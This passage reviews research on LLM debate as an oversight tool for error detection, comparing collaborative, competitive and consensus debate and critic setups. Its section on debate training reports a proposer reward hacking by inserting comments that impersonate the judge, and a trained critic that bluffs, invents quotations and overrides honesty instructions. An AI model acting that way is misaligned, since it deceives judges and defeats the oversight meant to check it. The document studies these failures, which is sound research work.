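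The usual formula tends to make such margins too narrow. In simulations with 100 items, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely for the judge that caught all 87 maths errors, because it gives that judge's recall a margin of zero. Bowyer and colleagues instead use the four counts to simulate many sets of underlying rates that could have produced them, calculate the score for each set, and report the range that contains the middle 95%. For this judge's recall, the range is about 96% to just under 100%. The method also works for F scores. If researchers also publish the verdict on each item, others can compare two checkers item by item, which usually gives a narrower margin because both face the same easy and difficult cases.

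## Telling debaters to share evidence instead of competing

Chen and colleagues propose a fix called collaborative debate, which keeps the two debaters, their assigned sides and the judge. However, the debaters are told to provide evidence instead of trying to win, and they debate only if the two models disagree at the start. In the main experiment, GPT-4o mini and Llama scored an F2 of 86.3 with this procedure, compared with 57.3 under competition and 82.2 for the better model alone. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the new instructions, because they were introduced together with the rule for skipping debates.

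### The collaborative procedure

1. Both models check the answer on their own, with the ordinary instructions for a single checker.
2. If their verdicts match, that verdict is final.
3. If they differ, one debater defends "error" and the other "no error". In each round, each debater looks for what the other has missed.
4. A program compares their quotations with the task, as in the competitive procedure.
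5. The judge reads the transcript and picks a verdict.

With two rounds, a full debate takes seven model calls: two first answers, four messages and the judge's verdict. When the models agree, the check takes only two calls.

Before each message, a debater reasons in private. It picks two to four tests that would settle the question and applies each to both sides. It selects requirements from the task to quote. It then looks for the opponent's strongest correct point, which it must either accept or limit, and notes any change in its own view.

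The message to the judge lists the tests with a pass or fail for each side, and links each quotation to a claim. It also has to include the opponent's best point and one way the debater's own argument could be wrong. It ends with a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1.

The notebook problem breaks the rule against unnecessary information by including the year the shop opened. The debater for "no error" should now test the problem against that rule as well. The problem fails the test because a solver doesn't need the year. The debater can still argue that the year is harmless background, but if it follows its instructions, the judge will see the failed test next to that argument.

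The instructions still say that each debater is "assigned to defend" one verdict while the other debater defends the alternative. But every debate starts from a real disagreement, so each debater can defend the verdict it first reached on its own. The last line of the message also offers both verdicts, so a debater can concede.

The debaters still compete to some extent. They are told that the judge values things like decisive tests, new points and a willingness to accept valid objections, and that repetition and unsupported claims are penalized. A debater trying to win therefore has a reason to behave honestly. The judge's own instructions don't list these values. The judge is asked which debater is correct, just as in the competitive procedure.

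### The trouble with aiming for agreement

Letting the debaters work towards a shared answer could avoid the problems caused by competition, but a model with the correct answer might give it up.

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* reports a test of this with ten different groups of three models, drawn from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each group answered 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, and the researchers repeated this five times. They compared the group's majority answer before discussion with the one after two rounds. Discussion lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and benchmark. For example, the accuracy of two copies of Llama with one weaker Mistral fell from 51.8% to 43.6% on a test of general knowledge. Some groups gained, mostly on grade-school maths, where GPT-4o mini with two copies of Llama rose from 88.4% to 92.8%.

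Models that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other model in the group shared it. This is a serious weakness for error detection, where a model needs to keep its answer even if it is the only one to notice an error.

The researchers also told the models that only correctness counted, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and instructed them to maximise their total. The models abandoned correct answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. Asking a model to seek the truth evidently doesn't guarantee that it will resist a bad argument.

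The evidence from RealMistake is more mixed. In Chen and colleagues' earlier results, GPT-4o mini scored only 61.0 when it sought consensus with Mistral 7B, below Mistral's own 65.3. They say strong models gave up correct judgements to agree with weaker ones. But the scores for Llama and GPT-4o mini changed a lot between versions of the paper. With Llama as the first debater, consensus-seeking debate went from 76.4 to 85.5, less than a point behind collaborative debate at 86.2. In the latest version, it also beats the better single model over ten runs with this pair. Consensus looks riskier when one model is much weaker than the other. Llama and GPT-4o mini are about equally good at finding errors, so neither loses much by deferring to the other.

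### How much collaboration gains

Over ten runs, collaborative debate between GPT-4o mini and Llama beat the better single model by 2.6 points of F2 in one order and 2.1 in the other. That is a little over half of what the single runs suggested. An earlier version of the ten-run results, with nearly the same averages, shows which tasks the gain came from:

| Method | Maths problems | Fact verification | Answerability | Average F2 |
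|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini alone | 88.8 | 78.7 | 75.1 | 80.9 |
| Llama alone | 87.1 | 82.3 | 62.5 | 77.3 |
| Vote, with disagreements settled at random | 88.6 | 81.2 | 68.4 | 79.4 |
| Competitive debate | 77.0 | 63.8 | 46.1 | 62.3 |
| Collaborative debate | 89.5 | 85.4 | 75.2 | 83.4 |

Collaboration clearly beat both models on fact verification, where the debaters have excerpts to quote, and was about level with GPT-4o mini on the other two tasks. Without debate, Llama does better on fact verification and GPT-4o mini does better on the rest. Using the better model for each task would average 82.1, and collaboration averages 1.3 points more.

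The gain from collaboration also depends on the partner. When Chen and colleagues paired GPT-4o mini with Mistral Small, collaborative debate averaged 79.4 over ten runs, against 81.0 for the better of the two models working alone. In the main experiment, GPT-4o mini gained nothing from working with DeepSeek-R1 (82.1 with it and 82.2 alone). Collaboration is far less harmful than competition in all these pairings, but it doesn't reliably beat a single model. All of these averages are below the roughly 89 that a program would score by flagging every answer.

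A debate uses more computation than a single check, so Chen and colleagues compared it with a vote over 14 answers from one model, which used about 14,700 tokens per item. The vote scored 82.0 with GPT-4o mini and 77.4 with Llama. Adding more answers did not steadily improve the score, presumably because a model that overlooks something tends to overlook it every time. The debate scored 86.3 with about the same number of tokens, but that figure comes from the favourable single run. Using the ten-run average of 83.4 reduces the debate's lead over GPT-4o mini's vote from 4.3 points to 1.4.

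However, only a full debate uses roughly 14,700 tokens, and items on which the models agree need just two calls. In practice, the debate could use far fewer tokens than this comparison implies.

### Skipping the items on which both models agree

The skip rule prevents the forced debates that did so much damage under competition. Chen and colleagues also tested competitive debate with this rule, to separate the rule's effect from the effect of the instructions. They plot the scores but don't state them in the text, though the main results show how large the rule's effect can be.

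When GPT-4o mini debated DeepSeek-R1 competitively on the maths problems, the judge caught only 30 of the 87 faulty answers, although both models had flagged at least 72 of them beforehand. With the skip rule, those 72 flags would have stood. Even if the judge had then decided every disputed item wrongly, F2 would have been about 76, compared with 39 for competitive debate and 91 for collaborative debate. In this case, the skip rule could account for at least 37 of the 51 points between competitive and collaborative debate, even without the new instructions.

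The rule's drawback is that it makes shared mistakes final. GPT-4o mini and Llama each wrongly flagged 44 of the 53 sound maths answers, so both must have flagged at least 35 of the same ones. Collaborative debate can't correct these shared errors because no debate takes place on those answers.

This leaves the disputed items as the test of the debate, and on those the judge mostly sided with whichever debater said "error". The counts recovered from the F scores give only a range for how many items were disputed. On maths, GPT-4o mini and Llama disagreed about between 11 and 21 of the 140 answers. The judge flagged all three of the disputed answers that were faulty, but also at least 72% of the sound ones. On answerability questions, it flagged at least 80% of the faulty disputed answers and at least 68% of the sound ones.

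Flagging an answer whenever either model flags it could give a similar result without a debate. This rule would score between 89.1 and 90.1 on maths, compared with 90.1 for collaborative debate, and between 81 and 91 on answerability, compared with 83. It needs two calls per item and no judge. The random vote that Chen and colleagues use as a baseline is much easier to beat on F2 than this rule, because it throws away half of the disputed flags. Fact verification might show a clearer benefit from the debate itself, but the published scores for that task don't yield consistent counts.

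The debates with DeepSeek-R1 are more encouraging. On maths, GPT-4o mini as the judge flagged 80% to 91% of the disputed faulty answers but only 55% to 59% of the disputed sound ones, so it could tell them apart to some extent. It still made 35 mistakes in total, more than the 28 DeepSeek-R1 made on its own.

The skip rule also helps explain why the choice of judge seems to matter little. Chen and colleagues report that swapping the judge between GPT-4o mini and Llama changed the average F2 of collaborative debate by 0.03 points, and conclude that any competent judge can evaluate the transcripts. On maths, however, the judge decided at most 21 of the 140 items, so even a poor judge could have done only limited harm.

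### Which instructions matter

To find out which parts of the instructions help, Chen and colleagues removed three of them one after another, with Llama as the judge:

| Instructions | Maths problems | Fact verification | Answerability | Average F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 90.1 | 89.0 | 79.7 | 86.3 |
| Without quotations | 89.7 | 88.3 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Also without stated confidence | 89.2 | 86.7 | 82.1 | 86.0 |
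| Also without naming a weakness in one's own case | 89.9 | 84.1 | 82.8 | 85.6 |

Removing all three parts lowered the average score by less than one point, but fact verification fell by 4.9 points while answerability rose by 3.1. In the ten-run experiment, answerability scores varied by almost 4 points from run to run and fact verification scores by little more than 1. The rise in answerability could therefore easily be chance, but the fall in fact verification is probably real. The three parts seem worth keeping when the task includes text that the debaters can quote.

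Chen and colleagues compare the 85.6 that collaborative debate scored without the three parts with the 57.3 for competitive debate, and conclude that the collaborative structure provides the main advantage. But Llama judged the collaborative debates, and GPT-4o mini judged the competitive ones. With Llama as the judge, competitive debate scored 80.2 in a single run, which reduces the gap from 28 points to about 5. The true gap is probably larger, since competitive debate with Llama as the judge averaged only 71.0 over ten runs. Consensus-seeking debate, also judged by Llama, scored 85.5, practically the same as collaborative debate without the three parts.

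The test with two copies of GPT-4o mini provides better evidence for the instructions. Two copies should agree at temperature 0, so with the skip rule they would never debate and would score the same as one copy. Yet collaborative debate between the copies averaged 80.9, compared with 82.2 for one copy, and the score fell to 74.4 when Mistral 7B replaced GPT-4o mini as the judge. Changing the judge couldn't make that much difference if the judge were rarely needed. Unless the copies often disagreed, they must have debated even when they gave the same verdict.

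This test appears to compare the competitive and collaborative instructions without the skip rule. Competition between the copies scored 61.2 with GPT-4o mini as the judge and 53.2 with Mistral, and collaboration scored about 20 points higher with either judge. Under the collaborative instructions, a debater that has to defend a verdict it has just rejected can say so, which may be why forced debates do less harm there. Mistral scored 74.4 when judging collaborative debates, compared with 65.3 when checking answers alone, but competitive debates made it do worse than it did alone. A weak judge can apparently benefit from stronger debaters if they aren't competing, although using GPT-4o mini's verdict directly would have been more accurate.

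The test doesn't reveal which of the remaining instructions are responsible. Chen and colleagues change several at once and don't test them separately:

- the stated goal of finding the truth together
- the decisive tests that each debater applies to both sides
- the duty to state the opponent's best point and accept it if it is valid
- the freedom to end with the other verdict
- the list of what the judge supposedly rewards

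The stated goal is the most prominent difference, but the failed payoff instructions in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* are a reason to doubt that it accounts for most of the effect. I expect applying the same tests to both sides to matter more, because it gives a debater something specific to do and the judge something specific to check.

### Right verdicts and right reasons

A judge can correctly decide that an answer contains an error but misidentify the error. Chen and colleagues therefore checked whether the debates identified the mistakes that human annotators had found in the maths problems. The debaters were Llama and DeepSeek-R1.

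| Kind of mistake | Llama alone | DeepSeek-R1 alone | Competitive | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong kind of number | 17.6% | 38.2% | 38.2% | 44.1% |
| Required phrase missing or misused | 50.0% | 58.3% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| Ambiguous or unanswerable question | 30.0% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| Required content missing | 14.3% | 14.3% | 0% | 28.6% |
| Calculation error | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 50.0% |

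Collaborative debate did at least as well as every alternative in each row, but the differences come from very few cases. The percentages are consistent with groups of 34, 12, 10, 7 and 2 mistakes. If those are the actual group sizes, collaborative debate found 29 of the 65 mistakes, DeepSeek-R1 working alone found 26, and competitive debate found 23.

The same collaborative debates flagged 84 of the 87 faulty answers but identified fewer than half of the mistakes that people had labelled. Many correct verdicts must therefore have rested on some other objection, or on only part of what was wrong. This makes little difference if the goal is only to reject faulty answers. But if someone sends the judge's explanation back to the first model for a correction, the model may fix the wrong thing.

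Chen and colleagues also tried the procedure outside error detection, on maths problems, with two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Collaboration made no difference on easy problems. On 30 competition problems, the collaborating models solved six with a budget of 16 calls, while the better single model solved four. With four or eight calls, the collaborating models solved only three. These numbers are too small to support a claim about mathematical reasoning.

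The effect was much larger in the safety test, which measured how often attempts to obtain harmful output succeeded. The single models let through 10% to 32% of attempts, depending on the model and the number of calls, and consensus-seeking debate let through 20% to 23%. Collaborative debate never let through more than 0.3%. But this measure doesn't count refusals of harmless requests, so a system that refused every request would get a perfect score of zero. Two models looking for each other's oversights may simply become very cautious, as the judge did with the disputed maths answers.

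### Letting the debaters change sides

No other group appears to have repeated the collaborative procedure on RealMistake. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest outside evidence, using a procedure that assigns the models no sides. Two strong models answer a question separately, then read each other's arguments for up to five turns, stopping if they agree. In each turn, a model looks for the crux, the premise or step that the disagreement depends on, and then keeps its answer or adopts the other one. A weaker model reads the transcript and gives the final answer.

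Jiang and colleagues used 620 cases from three sets of very difficult questions, and kept only those on which exactly one of the two models was right at first. Choosing between the two answers at random would therefore be correct half the time. The judges were GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. The table shows the average accuracy in per cent.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
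|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Competitive debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Judge reads independent advice from both | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Discussion with freedom to switch | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Stronger adviser alone | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Competitive debate was no better than the coin toss, and the judge did better when it read two essays from models that never saw each other's arguments. This result, from newer models and different questions, supports the view that competition itself does harm. Discussion did better than both, but overall it didn't match the stronger adviser working alone, and only the second pair of advisers gained from talking.

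The judge had very little effect on these results, because the models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases and GPT-4o mini accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. Most of the wrong verdicts must therefore come from what Jiang and colleagues call agreement traps, in which both models settle on the wrong answer although one of them started with the right one. On the hardest set, Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 led the judges to the correct answer only 38% of the time, while Claude alone was right on 64% of those questions. Letting debaters switch sides brings back the main weakness of consensus-seeking debate. Keeping them on assigned sides, as Chen and colleagues do, at least ensures that the judge hears from both.

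Jiang and colleagues also found that discussion's advantage over competitive debate depends on the judge being weak. For GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, discussion was 6.3 points better with the weakest judges and about 3 points worse with stronger ones. A strong judge can apparently learn something from the debaters' disagreement that is lost when they agree on an answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are generally honest, and acknowledge that a dishonest model could mislead as easily in a discussion as in a debate.

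### Using confidence to decide who should give way

A discussion would be safer if models gave way only to partners who were likely to be right. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two changes to this end. First, the models start from a more varied set of answers, so that the correct one is more likely to be among them. Second, they state a calibrated confidence, meaning one that matches how often they are right, and consider each other's confidence when they revise their answers. With these changes, debate did better than both ordinary debate and a majority vote on six question-answering benchmarks.

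Choi and colleagues' model of belief shows why expressing confidence could help. In the earlier example, a debater with weights of 3 for the correct answer and 2 for a wrong one added 1 for its peer's answer, and its average confidence in the correct answer stayed at 60%. Now suppose the peer sounds surer when it is right, so the debater adds 2 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. Its confidence rises to 71% if the peer is right and falls to 50% if the peer is wrong. Since the peer is right 60% of the time, the average rises to about 63%, and further rounds can raise it again.

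This works only if models are more confident when they are right, which may not be true of the confidence they state. Jiang and colleagues recorded confidence as high, medium or low and converted these to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. They scored each value by its squared distance from the outcome, which was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. The models scored about 0.1 when they held or adopted the right answer and about 0.5 when they held or adopted the wrong one. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models are well calibrated when they move towards the truth. But a model that said "high" 80% of the time and "medium" otherwise, whether or not it was right, would get the same two scores.

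Stated confidence like this gives a partner or a judge almost no useful information, which may be why removing it from the collaborative instructions barely changed the average on RealMistake. Zhu and colleagues' method depends on calibrating the confidence scores first. A checking team could do this by counting how often each model is right at each confidence level it reports, using the team's own labelled answers.

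## When competition helps the judge

Several experiments have found that giving a model an opponent helps the judge. None of them used the competitive procedure that failed on RealMistake, and the differences in setting help explain why their results were better.

### Text that the judge cannot see

The clearest early gains came from debates about information that the judge didn't have. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) gave two strong models the information needed to answer a question, and each argued for a different answer. Weaker models that judged these debates picked the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 48% for a simple baseline. People did so 88% of the time, compared with 60%. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

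A judge that scores 48% on a choice between two answers is doing no better than chance, so any relevant fact from a debater is likely to help. In error detection, however, the judge already has the task and the answer.

Chen and colleagues adapted their scheme from *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), which extended the test to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed, on every task. Consultancy was a weak baseline because the consultant was randomly assigned the correct answer or an incorrect one, so a judge who always believed it would be right half the time.

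Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that judges did better with debate than when answering the question alone if the debaters held text that the judges lacked. Results on the other tasks were mixed. When the models could choose which answer to defend, wrong answers convinced judges less often in debate than in consultancy.

### A critic that may agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, went further and let the critic decide whether to oppose the proposer. In their proposer-critic debate, a proposer writes a solution, and a critic reads it and agrees or disagrees. Both argue for their positions over two rounds, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. Both debaters can win, so the debate isn't zero-sum. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defends the same solution without a critic. This is a fairer baseline than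 a consultant with an assigned side, because the proposer always defends its own answer.

The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model infers a rule from example grids. The score was macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 for correct solutions and its F1 for wrong ones. The last two columns of the table show how often, when its verdict was right, the judge had checked the solution itself.

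| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

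The gain for the largest Qwen model fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, and Elasky and colleagues treat this smaller figure as the more reliable estimate. The last two results are compatible with no effect.

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that held in the three successful pairings but in neither of the other two. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at this than its judge was when the judge read the solution alone, and the critic in the last pairing was only 0.7 points better. Those two judges also tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. The debaters in all five pairings were better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that advantage isn't enough by itself.

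The two conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, so the results can't show whether both are necessary. The conditions may also be side effects of using more capable models.

A judge can raise its macro-F1 just by rejecting more solutions, but that doesn't fully explain the rise here. When the judge saw the largest Qwen model's first message as critic along with the solution, it accepted 1.8 percentage points more of the correct solutions and 35.0 points fewer of the wrong ones. Balanced accuracy therefore rose by 18.4 points, the average of the two improvements. It also rose by 16.4 points for the Gemini pairing, 12.4 for Opus and 2.0 for the smaller Qwen models, but fell by 1.8 for gpt-oss.

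### What a free critic tells the judge

When a critic can choose its side, the judge can learn from that choice before hearing any arguments. Suppose the judge thinks a solution is equally likely to be right or wrong, and the critic correctly classifies 80% of right solutions and 80% of wrong ones. The critic is then four times as likely to reject a wrong solution as a right one. If it disagrees with the proposer, the judge should be 80% sure that the solution is wrong. A critic told to attack would disagree either way, so the judge would learn nothing from its disagreement.

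This fits the finding that rebuttals neither helped nor hurt. When Elasky and colleagues removed everything after the critic's first message, the judges in the three successful pairings gave the same verdict on 94% to 99% of the solutions. On RealMistake, by contrast, competitive debate became less accurate as it grew longer.

It also means that much of the benefit is available without a debate. In the successful pairings, the judge scored within 3 points of the critic, so accepting the critic's verdict would have worked about as well. A judge may still be useful if nobody trusts the critic, but it would then have to catch the critic's mistakes, and matching the critic's score is not evidence that it can.

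A stronger judge leaves even less for the debate to add. Elasky and colleagues had the largest Qwen model judge its own debates on the programming problems:

| What the judge reads | Qwen3.5-35B as the judge | Qwen3.5-122B as the judge |
|---|---|---|
| The solution alone | 66.1 | 80.1 |
| The solution and its defence (consultancy) | 69.2 | 80.5 |
| The solution and the critic's first message | 84.6 | 84.7 |
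| The full debate | 83.3 | 83.7 |

With the stronger judge, debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, because that judge could already recognise most mistakes. With simpler instructions the lead was 1.9 points, which chance could explain. For an error checker, the important comparison is between the weaker judge's score of 83.3 after a full debate and the stronger model's 80.1 from the solution alone. Debate is still ahead by about 3 points, but that is far less than its 14.0-point lead over consultancy.

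More argument on one side didn't help the judge in the same way. When the judge read two independent consultants on the programming problems, its score rose by 2.1 points in one pairing, which could be chance, and fell by 5.6 in another. The critic's advantage over consultancy therefore doesn't come only from using more computation.

Elasky and colleagues had earlier seen debate fail badly on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks. With debate, judges approved 90% of the solutions that failed the benchmark's tests, compared with 30% when they saw only a solution. The cause was often an error in the benchmark. In one task, the description specified a series of dates that included both endpoints. From January 1 to January 10 that makes ten dates, but the test was written for nine. The debaters wrote code that followed the description, and the judge's approval of it counted as a mistake.

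Their review found at least one flaw in 57% of the tasks, most often an ambiguous description. A critic can also exploit these flaws by truthfully reporting that sound code will fail the test. Anyone planning a debate about whether an answer meets its requirements should clarify them first, or the debaters may argue about wording that has no single correct reading.

### Training a proposer against a critic

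In the debates so far, the models followed instructions and did not learn from winning. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) instead trained a model to solve maths problems, using another model's verdicts as the reward. This kind of training often leads to reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's errors instead of getting better at the task.

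The debate version works as follows:

1. The proposer solves a problem and gives a final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
4. The proposer's reward, r, is the share of the eight verdicts in its favour. The critic's reward is 1 − r.

If six of the judge's eight verdicts favour the proposer, the proposer gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, plays both roles and learns from both. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stays fixed. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the test problems, slightly more than the proposer solved at the start, but the proposer soon overtook it. The correct answers were known but used only to measure progress.

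They measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct answers accepted, TN the number of wrong answers rejected, FP the number of wrong answers accepted, and FN the number of correct answers rejected. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores about 0. On RealMistake's maths problems, GPT-4o mini alone would score 0.26 and DeepSeek-R1 alone 0.57.

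Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily during training. The proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined. The proposer had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

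With the critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and the proposer's accuracy held up after its peak. Proposers peaked at 74.7% accuracy on the test problems with a critic and 72.6% without one. A proposer rewarded according to the true answers reached 77.3%. The critic therefore recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the accuracy the proposer lost by learning from a fallible judge.

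The judge's stability matters more than the two-point difference in peak accuracy, because on tasks without an answer key nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and might start to decline. Slower learning may explain part of that stability, though. To keep the two-player training stable, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions.

The study also has a different purpose from error detection. In the team's summary of the work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that after training they keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the critic. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who makes the strongest case whatever the truth is. The critic may lie, as long as the pressure it creates improves the proposer's answers. A lying critic is a more serious problem for someone who needs a correct verdict on a particular answer.

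### What the trained critic learned

The critic did learn to lie and bluster. Before the team set a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game. Even with a limit, it used bold type and capital letters and told the judge that the flaw it described was catastrophic and irrefutable.

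The team also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. Against this judge, the critic mostly bluffed. It invented quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge often believed the critic. The quotation check in error detection would catch the invented quotations but not the false claims about the problem.

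Letting the proposer reply to the critique partly made up for the judge's weakness. The weaker judge remained more reliable with a rebuttal than with a critique alone, and the proposer became almost as accurate as it was with the normal judge and no rebuttal. With the normal judge, a rebuttal brought no advantage. The proposer also resorted to capital letters and accusations in its rebuttals.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restricts the players. Their word limits are a crude restriction, because a critic with a subtle but valid objection may need more than 150 words to explain it.

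Instructions to be honest did not restrain the critic either. In most runs, it was told to act as an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions and raises only errors that matter. It often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved just like a critic told to attack. The collaborative instructions that Chen and colleagues propose seem to help models that haven't been trained to win, but rewards for winning would probably override those instructions too.

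The rewards could also override bad instructions. When the team told the proposer to give wrong answers, it did so at first but then learned to ignore the instruction, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as before. Solving the problem was evidently an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer.

A further experiment suggests that the judge limits what an honest critic can achieve. The team used the true answers to train a critic in two ways. The critic learned to classify solutions well when its reward depended on its own classifications, but improved only slowly when its reward depended on getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. It could work out which solutions were wrong but had trouble convincing the judge, which is a reason to look at the critic's own verdict as well as the judge's in a one-off check.

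Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at DeepMind contrast their results with a similar experiment that Wells and colleagues published on the forum LessWrong in 2026. In both experiments, the proposer became more accurate while the critic learned to mislead. But in the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the critic learned to win with spurious critiques, and reward hacking got worse. Their model had almost mastered the problems before training began, which may be why they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. The DeepMind team used harder problems and more capable models, so the experiments don't show which difference kept the DeepMind team's judge stable.

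### Selecting arguments instead of training debaters

Training is expensive, so Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) at Arcadia Alignment imitated it by writing many arguments and selecting the ones that the judge favoured. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500 per question. If J(a, c) is the judge's estimate that solution a is correct after reading critique c, the ideal procedure selects the solution that reaches

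max_a min_c J(a, c)

The procedure takes the most damaging critique of each solution, then picks the solution that best survives its critique. Gould and colleagues approximated this by selecting from smaller samples, usually of ten. They could strengthen the proposer and the critic separately, which is difficult in training.

On ten programming problems, selecting the solution the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, even though the judge's ratings rose. Adding a critic reversed this fall and also helped with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Rebuttals raised accuracy further on code and ARC puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs, where giving the proposer more reasoning tokens worked better than debate. Gould and colleagues ran the main experiment on only 28 questions, chosen from those the proposer usually got wrong.

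The critic in this experiment was instructed never to concede, so a critic can be useful even when it isn't free to concede. But selecting the most damaging of ten critiques was no better than using an ordinary one, within the margin of error. In a follow-up posted with the report, averaging the judge's estimates over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, while choosing the harshest critique usually added little. The benefit seems to come from having criticism at all, and there is little evidence that the criticism has to be competitive.

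In the DeepMind team's preliminary experiments, by contrast, a critic that didn't learn alongside the proposer was no better than no critic. The results may be compatible, because a proposer has many more chances to find a fixed critic's weaknesses during a long training run than when someone picks the best of ten solutions. Gould and colleagues suggest that a better critic might help only under stronger selection.

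One example also shows how an argument can persuade the judge without being correct. A programming problem asks how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point of a network. The proposer's formula gives 6 for a centre with two neighbours. In one critique, the critic also calculated 6 but called the match accidental, which left the judge 59% confident in the solution. In a more successful critique, the critic calculated 4 and declared the formula wrong, which reduced the judge's confidence to zero.

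Both critiques are mistaken. The first move reaches one neighbour, and getting from there to the other takes four more moves on average, for a total of 5. The formula is wrong, so the second critique led to the right verdict, but its false calculation would have been just as convincing against a formula that correctly gave 5. The judge had to answer in one word, with no room to redo the sum.

### People and weaker models as judges

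Most of these judges were models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports experiments with 507 people and a range of AI judges. The questions used ten pairs of statements, one true and one false, about each of ten scientific and technological developments. One pair, for example, is about whether the United States restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. The researchers wrote the statements and did not have experts verify them.

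Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the two statements in three turns of at most 100 words. They wrote at the same time and could not choose sides. The participants gave an answer and a confidence rating before and after reading. About half of those in each condition started with a correct general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft exist, and half with a false one. Some participants questioned a single consultant instead of reading a debate, and the consultant defended either the true or the false statement.

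Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The gain from debate was statistically significant, but the group started below 50%, and guessing again at random would be expected to bring it up to 50%. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, which gives the final 57.6% a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so on its own that score isn't reliably better than chance.

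Other results make the benefit more believable. In another condition, people read debates and then discussed them in groups. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading, though this gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and the discussion did not improve it further. A majority vote of people's answers was right 43.1% of the time before they read a debate and 62.5% afterward, or 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence.

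Confident answers were also more likely to be right. Among people who read debates alone or before a group discussion, 61.3% of all answers were right, compared with 74.0% of answers given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A team with human judges could accept the confident answers and send the rest for another check, though it would have to test the threshold on its own material.

The table compares people with AI judges that had no belief planted in their instructions.

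| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

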